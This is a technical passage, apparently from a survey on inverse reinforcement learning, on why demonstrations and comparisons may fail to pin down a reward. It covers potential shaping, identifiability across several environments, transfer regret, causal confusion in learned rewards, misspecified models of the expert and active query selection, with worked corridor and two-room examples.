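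Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this rule with an added preference for rewards that are mostly zero. Their mazes were 10-by-10 grids in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the expert's complete policy in a single maze, so there was no sampling error. Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes with several settings of the rule, and even the best combination of maze and setting left an error of more than 5 in the worst cell. A learner that ignored the expert and guessed 5 for every cell would have had a worst-cell error of 5.

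### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward never affect an optimal expert's behaviour in any environment. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the most important kind, potential shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

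The expert gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the first state, so the total rewards of all trajectories from the same start change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If episodes end, the final state's potential must be zero, because the expert never leaves that state to cancel it.

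In the corridor with $x = 0$, if cell 4 has a potential of 1 and every other cell has a potential of 0, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 now has a reward of 0.9, and the last step into cell 5 has a reward of 0. Waiting in cell 4 has a reward of $-0.1$, and stepping back to cell 3 has a reward of $-1$. The expert still walks the same route, but a learner that settled on this reward would conclude that the expert wanted to reach cell 4.

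Conversely, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can alter the optimal policy in some environment. Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 is such a change. It doesn't affect what an expert in cell 4 does, but an expert in cell 2 would turn round and walk left.

### Ambiguity that other environments can remove

Amin and Singh use this difference to divide the ambiguity into two kinds. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both in every environment with the same states. For rewards that depend only on the state, they proved that two rewards are equivalent exactly when you can turn one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This kind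 of ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call representational, is harmless.

They put the zero reward in the same category. An expert who wants nothing may act exactly as an expert with real wants would, so no series of experiments can rule out the zero reward, and the learner has to assume that the expert wants something. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the expert goes on receiving it for ever. In the corridor, where episodes end, an extra reward of 1 for every step would make waiting in cell 4 for ever worth 10 and stepping into cell 5 worth only 2, so the expert would never take that step.

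The remaining ambiguity is experimental, meaning that it comes from watching the expert in too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an expert takes the shortest path to one goal from everywhere in a maze. The expert may value only that goal, or it may also value a second cell a little and pass through it whenever this adds no steps. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this maze, but different behaviour when the walls are moved. If the expert goes to the second cell when it is at most 4 steps away and the goal is at least 11, the second cell must have some value, and the distances limit how small that value can be. In the corridor, a wall between cells 4 and 5 would reveal the sign of $x$, since the expert would then walk to cell 1 only if it was worth something. A learner that can choose its environments can look for such cases.

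Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for this, which also applies to comparisons. Let $f(r)$ be the data that reward $r$ would produce in unlimited quantity, and let $g(r)$ be whatever the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. Demonstrations from cell 4 are sufficient for a learner that will always start in cell 4, but not for one that may have to start in cell 2.

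### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues worked out how much the learner can infer from the mistakes of an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises reward plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its own choices, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. The expert's policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

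where $Q$ and $V$ now include the value of future entropy. Taking logarithms of the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

Belomestny and colleagues use the same formula to turn a cloned policy into a reward. Unlimited demonstrations supply $\pi$ and the dynamics, but not $V$. Cao and colleagues proved that $V$ can be any function of the state. For each choice of $V$, exactly one reward makes $V$ the true value function and the observed policy the expert's best.

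Counting also shows that the policy can't determine the reward. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 entries, but the policy has only 40 free entries because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state. A Boltzmann-rational expert leaves just as many undetermined, since its choices show how much worse each action is than the best one but not how good the state is. Lazzati and Metelli point out that none of the three standard models (optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational) yields a unique reward.

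The simplest choice is $V = 0$, which makes the reward $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s)$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward to represent all the others. Under it, every state is equally good, and an action's reward is higher the more likely the expert is to take it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but gives no information about the expert's goals. Behaviour in one environment can never refute the model, because the model can fit any policy that gives each action a nonzero probability.

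Economists encountered the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, their version of the model. They address it by assuming that the reward of one action, called the anchor action, is known in every state. For example, they might assume that doing nothing has a reward of 0. This adds one equation per state, which is enough to determine $V$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces this identification result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). But the data cannot test the assumed rewards, because any other values for the anchor action would fit the behaviour equally well.

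### What a second environment adds

Suppose the learner also observes the expert's policy in a second environment, with the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount. The formula for the reward holds in both environments, each with its own values, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Setting the two expressions for $r(s,a)$ equal gives

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = \left(V_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2\left[V_2(s')\right]\right) - \left(V_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1\left[V_1(s')\right]\right).$$

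The learner knows the left side. Each state and action gives one such equation, and each state has two unknowns, so 10 states and 5 actions give 50 equations in 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. The extra equations also let the learner check its assumptions about the expert, since some assumption must be wrong if no reward fits both policies.

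"Differ enough" has a precise meaning, which Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put in a form that is easy to check. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the transition matrices of action $a$ in the two environments, and stack one row of blocks for each of the $A$ actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

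$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_A} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_A} \end{pmatrix} = 2S - 1,$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations, and the missing 1 corresponds to the constant that no behaviour can reveal. Observing the same environment twice gives a rank of only $S$.

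Randomly generated pairs of environments usually meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Cao and colleagues ran a fitting algorithm from six random starting points on a task with 10 states. Given the exact policy for a discount of 0.95, the algorithm reproduced that policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward. When they also gave it the policy for a discount of 0.25, it consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

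### A case with two rooms

A task with two rooms and two buttons shows what the second environment contributes. The "stay" button keeps the expert in its current room, and "switch" moves it to the other. The discount is 0.9, and the entropy-regularised expert has $\beta = 1$. In either room, the expert has a 71% chance of pressing the button that leads to room 1.

One reward that explains this gives 1 for every step that begins in room 1, whichever button the expert presses. Both rooms offer the same choice of where to go next, so room 1 is worth 1 more than room 2. One step later, that difference is worth 0.9, so the expert presses the button that leads to room 1 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.9})$, or 71%. Another reward gives 0.9 for pressing "stay" in room 1 or "switch" in room 2, and nothing otherwise. The two rooms are then equally valuable, but the rewarded button still has an advantage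 of 0.9, so the expert again presses it 71% of the time. The expert therefore behaves the same way whether it likes being in room 1 or likes pressing the buttons that happen to lead there.

The table gives the probability that each expert presses "stay" in room 1 when the task changes. The last column gives roughly how many choices the learner must see in room 1 before the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, falls to half the gap between the two experts' probabilities.

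| Second environment | Expert who likes room 1 | Expert who likes the buttons | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71% | 71% | No number is enough |
| "Switch" fails half the time | 69% | 71% | 2,900 |
| Discount of 0.25 | 56% | 71% | 40 |
| The buttons exchange functions | 29% | 71% | 5 |

All three changes raise the rank to 3, as the condition requires for two states, so any of them would determine the reward up to a constant given unlimited data. With limited data, exchanging the buttons is several hundred times more efficient than making one of them unreliable. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, their equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies must not produce large errors in the reward. A second environment therefore makes it possible to estimate the reward, but an accurate estimate may still require a lot of data.

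Errors in the estimated dynamics matter too, because a small error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on how far the estimated matrix is from having a lower rank. With the unreliable switch, their test guarantees identifiability only if the learner knows the failure rate to within about one percentage point. The test is very cautious, since any failure rate above zero is enough for identifiability in this example.

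An assumption about the reward can replace a second environment. If the learner knew that the reward depended only on the room, it could use the original task alone to rule out the expert who likes the buttons and recover the advantage of 1 for room 1. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which this works. Unlike an anchor action, this assumption can conflict with the data. If the expert pressed "stay" 71% of the time in both rooms, no reward that depended only on the room would fit.

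### Where the theorems stop applying

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues consider exogenous variables, such as the weather, which the expert cannot influence. A reward that depends only on the weather is the same whatever the expert does, so it never affects the expert's choices. In their example, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts on its own. The model has 400 states, and two environments with different amounts of drift gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification. Once the learner assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it could recover the weights exactly. The undetermined part of the reward matters only if someone later gains control over the exogenous variable.

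The identification theorem also assumes that the reward depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads. Without this restriction, potential shaping leaves the demonstrator's behavior unchanged in every environment with the same discount, so changing the dynamics cannot reveal it. In the two rooms, a reward of 0.9 for each step that ends in room 1 is a shaped version of a reward of 1 for each step that begins there. Rewiring the buttons would not help distinguish these two rewards, but the difference is harmless as long as the discount stays the same, because both rewards lead to the same behavior.

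In practice the learner has only an estimate of the expert's policy, and the logarithm in the formula magnifies errors in the probabilities of rare actions. Suppose the expert takes some action 2% of the time and the learner sees 100 choices. There is a 13% chance that the action never appears, in which case its estimated reward is minus infinity. Belomestny and colleagues observe that work on identifiability mostly describes the set of rewards that fit, rather than how errors in an estimated policy affect the reward.

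The theorem depends most on the expert's noise. An exactly optimal expert's choices show which action is best but not by how much, so the learner gets an inequality for each rejected action instead of an equation. As Cao and colleagues point out, this reveals very little about the reward. A reward of 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for every other action always fits the demonstrations. A second environment adds more inequalities, which can narrow the set of possible rewards but do not usually reduce it to a single one.

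Demonstrations gradually become less informative about the reward as a noisy expert approaches perfection. In cell 2 of the corridor, a step left collects $x$ at once, so the frequency of that step measures $x$. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 2$ steps left 9.7% of the time if $x = 0$ and 1.4% of the time if $x = -1$, a difference that is visible within about a hundred choices. With $\beta = 10$, the expert steps left about once in 4,800 choices if $x = 0$ and about once in a hundred million if $x = -1$. The reward is identifiable in both cases, but with $\beta = 10$ the learner would in practice never collect enough data to tell how bad cell 1 is.

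To infer a reward from the expert's mistakes, the learner also needs the right model of those mistakes. If it does not know $\beta$, it can recover only the product $\beta r$, so the scale of the reward is also ambiguous. If the expert presses one button out of habit, the formula treats the habit as a preference. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the entropy model exactly and show that their results hold for a wider class of noise models, but the learner still has to know which one applies.

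Finally, the expert must visit every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a fixed environment and a fixed distribution of starting states, demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in states the expert never visits. A noisy expert eventually visits every state it can reach, but it may take a very long time to visit the ones it most wants to avoid. An optimal expert that starts in cell 4 never enters cells 1, 2 or 3, so its demonstrations contain no choices from the cells where $x$ matters most.

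## How a reward that fits one setting misleads in another

A learner that never finds out how bad cell 1 is loses nothing as long as it starts in cell 4. The gap in its knowledge can become costly when someone uses the reward elsewhere. Using a reward learned in some environments to train a policy in others is called transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure its success by regret. Let $J_P(\pi; r)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$ in an environment with dynamics $P$, and let $\pi_P(r)$ be the policy that maximises it. A learned reward $\hat r$ is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if, in every one of them,

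$$J_P(\pi_P(r); r) - J_P(\pi_P(\hat r); r) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is the expert's true reward.

Even a very large data set may not be enough to learn a reward that works in a new setting. The demonstrations may not determine some part of the reward that affects behaviour only when the dynamics change. For example, two features that always occur together in the data may occur separately in the new setting. The learner may also have the wrong model of how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward.

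### When the undetermined part starts to matter

Two environments that satisfy the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues determine the reward up to a constant, provided the learner knows the expert's policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of what can go wrong when the learner has only estimates. There are two states, and the expert earns 1 for every step that begins in the second. In one environment, actions don't affect where the expert goes. In another, one action in the first state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount $p$. The pair satisfies the rank condition for any $p$ above zero. Yet a reward with the sign reversed, which penalises the second state, fits the behaviour in the first environment perfectly and in the other almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, the policy trained on the reversed reward has a regret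 of about 4.81, when the total reward can't exceed 10.

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, an expert who likes the second state takes the critical action 49.8% of the time, and an expert who dislikes it takes the action 50.2% of the time. Telling the two experts apart, by the standard used for the two rooms, would take about 49,000 choices in the first state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect the expert's behaviour form a subspace, the higher-dimensional version of a line or plane. Demonstrations from one environment confine the learned reward to a strip around the true reward, running along that environment's subspace. A second environment adds a second strip, and the learned reward must lie where the two overlap. If the strips cross at a wide angle, the overlap is small, but if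 they are nearly parallel, it is long and thin, and a reward at its far end can be badly wrong.

The relevant angle is the second principal angle, $\theta_2$. (The first is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour in these tasks.) If the expert's regret under the learned reward is at most $\hat\varepsilon$ in both environments, the learned reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to every environment with the same states and actions, with

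$$\varepsilon = \frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the task and on how noisy the expert is. In the task with two rooms and two buttons, $\theta_2$ is about 84° if the buttons exchange functions in the second environment, and only 2.7° if the "switch" button fails half the time. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is then 2.2 in the first case and 1,800 in the second. By their bounds, reducing $\hat\varepsilon$ to a quarter takes sixteen times as many demonstrations, so halving a small angle also multiplies the demonstrations needed by sixteen.

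When a reward is learned in a single environment, the guarantee for using it in a new one is better the smaller the largest principal angle between the two environments. This angle matters even when the expert's policy is known perfectly. An environment with a slightly unreliable switch is therefore nearly useless as a second training environment but safe for using the learned reward, because an expert who likes room 1 and an expert who likes the buttons behave almost identically there.

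The theorem is more useful for comparing environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. For the two rooms, with $\beta = 1$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the published formula makes $C$ larger than $10^{15}$. The formula covers the worst case, and $C$ grows as the expert becomes more consistent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also ran experiments on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. They learned a reward from one expert facing a north wind and another facing an east wind, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. They then used that reward under a south wind and in a grid with rearranged controls. When the winds were stronger, the two training environments differed more and the reward transferred better.

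Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what more data can fix from what it cannot. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can observe the expert in a fixed set of environments. With $n$ demonstrations, their bound on the regret in a new environment has the form

$$\frac{\text{a constant}}{n} + \text{a bias},$$

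up to logarithms. The bias comes from combinations of features that matter in the new environment but have no effect on behaviour in any of the available ones. More demonstrations from the same set leave it unchanged, whereas adding a suitable environment can remove it.

The bias can be large enough to cancel the usual advantage of inferring a reward over copying the demonstrator's actions. Villin and colleagues trained several methods on 100 demonstrations from a single random environment with 20 states and tested them in 1,000 others. The worst regret was 0.18 for IRL and 0.15 for behavioural cloning. When they drew the training environment from a less evenly varied set, the figures rose to 0.24 and 0.20. The IRL learner made a new plan in each test environment, but demonstrations from one environment were not enough to determine the reward it used.

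### Data from the new environment

Sometimes a learner has data from the target environment, where it will use the reward, but no expert to imitate there. For example, a hospital might have records of how patients respond to treatment without knowing which of its doctors to imitate. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the learner has expert demonstrations from a source environment and a record of actions and their results from the target environment.

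The obvious method first estimates the reward from the demonstrations, then plans in the target as if that estimate were correct, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of this error but not errors in the estimated source dynamics. Their bound on the squared error in the target's Q-values shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when both data sets grow together. The regret bound depends on the square root of that bound, so halving the regret bound takes sixteen times as much data.

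They compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. Solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7. But regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because the two-stage method was already choosing nearly the same actions.

The guarantee requires the source data to cover the situations that a good policy would reach in the target. It also assumes that someone has already settled the ambiguity in the reward by a convention, such as making "no treatment" the anchor action. Suppose the expert in the two rooms prefers room 1, but the learner assumes that pressing "switch" is always worth 0. The learner then infers a reward of 0.47 for pressing "stay" in room 1 and −0.47 for pressing it in room 2, which fits the expert's behaviour perfectly. If the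 buttons exchange functions, the expert still heads for room 1 on 71% of steps, while a policy trained on the inferred reward does so on only 49%. A demonstration with the buttons exchanged would correct this, but more demonstrations with the original buttons or better data on the target's dynamics would not.

### A cautious choice among the rewards that fit

If no other demonstrations are available, the learner can still choose carefully among the rewards that fit. Suppose the expert in the corridor steps right from cells 2, 3 and 4, so $x$ is at most 0.81, and the learner assumes $x$ is at least −1. Someone then builds a wall between cells 4 and 5 and puts the learner in cell 2. It can step left and collect $x$, or stay where it is and collect nothing.

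In their 2025 paper on reward centroids, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli propose planning with the average reward over a bounded part of the feasible set. They derive a formula for this average, so the learner does not have to list the rewards or plan for each one. In the corridor, the average of $x$ between −1 and 0.81 is about −0.1, so the learner stays put.

Another rule is to minimise the worst regret that any feasible reward could produce:

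$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \left[J^*(r) - J(\pi; r)\right].$$

Staying could lead to a regret of 0.81, and stepping left could lead to a regret of 1. A learner that steps left with probability 45% and otherwise stays forever limits its worst expected regret to 0.45. Lazzati and Metelli's *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2026) shows more generally that the best reward to plan with depends on its intended use and need not be one that fits the data.

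These rules use the available information well but don't add any. In the corridor, the average depends on the assumed lower limit of −1, which the demonstrations don't constrain. With a lower limit of −0.5, the average would be about 0.16, and the learner would step left. A single demonstration by an optimal expert with the wall in place would show which way to step. Robust selection is therefore most useful when nobody can arrange such a demonstration, or when the learner has to act before receiving it.

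### Features that go together in the data

A reward can also fail in the environment where the learner collected its data, if training a policy on it leads to situations that the data rarely included. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, and in every comparison the two features differ by the same amount $\Delta$ between the options. The difference in return is then

$$G(A) - G(B) = (w_1 + w_2)\,\Delta,$$

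so the comparisons can reveal the sum of the weights but not which feature matters. A test on fresh comparisons from the same source would not expose the problem. If the features come apart in 1% of comparisons, a reward that gets all of those wrong can still be 99% accurate.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this on simulated robots. The three tasks were reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They took policies trained on the true reward, added varying amounts of random action to produce good and bad trajectories, and labelled pairs of trajectories without error. They then fitted a neural network to the labels and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table gives the network's accuracy on unseen comparisons when trained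 on the largest data set, and the success rates of the resulting policies.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with 780 comparisons | Success with 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward learned from the largest data set scored the failing policy above the successful one, so the fault was in the reward, not in the policy's training. In the robot feeding task, nearly every trajectory in the data approached the patient from the front, where moving the spoon forward also moves it closer to the mouth. So the network learned to reward forward movement, and the new policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. More data helped considerably in this task but very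 little in the other two.

Tien and colleagues found that the choice of inputs also mattered. Removing features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task, where the arm had learned to fold up and spin. Performance on the scratching task improved sharply when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch. In one feeding experiment, hiding information about the food from the reward network cut the success rate from 97% to 4%, even though a policy that also lacked this information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. A simulated running task, where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, was a partial exception to the pattern. In that task, 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward, and the remaining failures came mostly from policy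 training.

Demonstrations can cause the same confusion. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduces eight tasks in which a small robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. All the demonstrations for a task start from one arrangement. The tests change one thing at a time, such as the blocks' colours, shapes, number or positions, or the friction of the floor. If the demonstrator only ever pushes a red square into a corner, the demonstrations don't show whether the colour matters.

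Toyer and colleagues tested behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation, which trains a classifier to tell the expert from the learner and rewards the learner when the classifier mistakes it for the expert. Both relied heavily on the original arrangement. Standard remedies, such as adding random rotations and colour changes to the training images, made the policies less sensitive to small visual changes but were not enough when the new arrangement required substantially different behaviour. Both methods produce a policy that runs unchanged in the new arrangement, so the results are better evidence about copying than about transferring a reward. The designers chose arrangements from which a person could work out the goal. People can presumably do this because they already know which features of a task tend to matter.

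*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), a later paper on comparisons, treats the problem as a general one. It calls the problem reward confusion and relates it to a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. However, those agents were trained with the true reward, so the result shows that a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward.

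Choosing the data should help here, because cases that separate the features exist and can be included. A few comparisons with the spoon behind the patient's head would contradict the feeding robot's reward. But collecting data from the current policy may not find such cases. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, accuracy on the test comparisons was still high and performance was still poor. They did not look for the comparisons that would best distinguish between rival rewards, so a more selective method might still work.

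### When mistakes look like preferences

In the problems so far, the learner has had a correct model of the expert. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that without such a model, behaviour does not constrain the reward at all. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. For every reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the expert's policy.

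An expert who steps right from cell 4 may be a perfect planner who wants to reach cell 5, or one who hates cell 5 and always picks the worst action by its own standards. Maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative, so these two experts behave identically in every environment, and no choice of environments can distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones, because some of them are about as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. For example, adding two minus signs turns a sensible explanation into a perverse one that fits the same behavior. They also argued that the true account of a person is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, since it has to describe the person's biases as well as what they do.

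On this argument, a learner can still work out what people want, but it needs an assumption about how they err that their behaviour cannot supply. Assuming that people generally do better than chance by their own standards is enough to exclude the perverse planner. The learner needs a more detailed assumption to tell whether someone who keeps buying cigarettes wants to smoke or wants to stop and cannot.

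Another approach is to learn the expert's biases from tasks where the reward is already known. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using a neural network as the planner. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong planner, but the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain.

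In practice, the learner's model will be wrong in some respects. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2023) examines which errors it can tolerate. The Boltzmann-rational model explains any mixture of actions by giving higher Q-values to the more frequent ones. If the expert's most frequent actions are optimal, the inferred reward will therefore have the right optimal policy in that environment, even if the expert's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann pattern. A wrong value of $\beta$ only changes the scale of the reward. However, the standard models do not tolerate a wrong discount or wrong dynamics. Potential shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged under one discount can change it under another, so the learner may settle on a reward whose optimal policy is wrong.

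Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. In the corridor, suppose $x = -1$ and the expert in cell 2 is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$, except that it steps left by mistake once in a thousand choices. The Boltzmann formula makes such a step almost impossible for this reward. A learner that sees only choices from cell 2, but enough of them to measure how often the expert steps left, will infer that $x$ is about 0.16. If the mistake happens once in a hundred choices, the estimate rises to 0.39. With a wall in front of cell 5, the learner would then walk into the cell that the expert most wants to avoid. Collecting more choices from cell 2 would only make the learner more confident in its wrong estimate.

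The damage is smaller if the expert always behaves as if it were pursuing some reward close to the true one. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee then holds with an additional bias, proportional to the expert's regret, that more demonstrations cannot remove. If the only error is in $\beta$, this regret grows at most with the square of the relative error. The expert whose hand slips does not meet the condition, because an expert that had $x = 0.16$ would walk to cell 1 when the wall was there, and this one goes there only when its hand slips.

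### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the expert's mistakes in detail. They assume only that the learner knows a limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is. If demonstrator $k$ has a regret of at most $\varepsilon_k$, the true reward must satisfy

$$J^*(r) - J^{k}(r) \le \varepsilon_k,$$

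where $J^k(r)$ is the demonstrator's return under $r$. This puts a ceiling on the non-compatibility of Lazzati and colleagues, with a separate ceiling for each demonstrator. The learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits at once. An additional demonstrator can only shrink this set, and it is most likely to do so if it visits situations that the others did not.

Kim and colleagues proved that the set can approach the rewards for which the optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires the demonstrators' limits to be nearly tight and their behavior to be varied enough to rule out every reward that is badly wrong. Kim and colleagues also constructed cases where maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error while the error bound for their own approach becomes as small as desired.

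In their main experiment, a 20-by-20 grid contained 20 portals that served as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew about only one. The researchers measured the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, which is 0 if the policy is also optimal under that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, regret fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give higher rewards to actions that appear more often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

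They found a similar difference with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The reward their method learned from all five demonstrators ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The limits $\varepsilon_k$ are an example of the outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is needed. The learner discards the true reward if a limit is too strict and keeps many wrong ones if it is too loose. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but acknowledge that better methods are still needed. With good limits, choosing the data helps because a new demonstrator with different skills is more useful than another with the same skills.

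### Active selection with the wrong model

An active learner uses its model of the expert twice, first to predict which question will be most informative and then to interpret the answer. If the model is wrong, well-chosen questions can make the learner confident of a wrong conclusion sooner. Suppose the expert in the corridor is exactly optimal, with $x = 0.6$ and a discount of 0.5, but the learner assumes a discount of 0.9. The expert steps left from cell 2, because 0.6 now is worth more to it than 1 two steps later, and steps right from cell 3. The learner infers that $x$ is between 0.81 and 1, which excludes the true value of 0.6.

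Choosing other corridors does not expose the mistake, because the wrong discount and the wrong $x$ compensate for each other in corridors of every length. For example, if the learner asks for a demonstration that starts one step from the left end and two steps from the right, the expert steps left, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 1 without producing a contradiction.

The error matters once chance is involved. Suppose an agent must choose between stepping into cell 1 for certain and a gamble that leads immediately to cell 5 with probability 80% and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. The expert takes the gamble, which is worth 0.8 to it, because stepping into cell 1 is worth only 0.6. A learner that estimates $x \ge 0.9$ chooses cell 1 instead and earns 0.2 less than the expert on average.

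The learner could have discovered its mistake by asking the expert about this gamble, but under its model the answer is already certain, so the expected information gain is zero. It would instead ask about gambles with probabilities between 90% and 100%, where it is uncertain of the answer. The expert would accept every one of them, and the learner's estimate of $x$ would settle at 0.9. To detect the wrong discount, the learner would have to ask the expert some questions whose answers it thought it knew.

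## Choosing which situations to ask the expert about

A learner that chooses its own questions has to rate them before it knows the answers. Suppose the environment is fixed and the learner can only choose the state in which the expert starts. An acquisition function scores every possible starting state. The learner requests a demonstration from the highest-scoring state, updates its posterior over rewards, and scores all the states again.

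### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a foregone conclusion. The expected information gain (EIG) of a query is the average amount by which the answer will reduce the entropy of the posterior over rewards. For a demonstration $\tau$ from state $s$, given the data $D$ so far, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r, s}\left[\log p(\tau \mid r, s) - \log p(\tau \mid s, D)\right].$$

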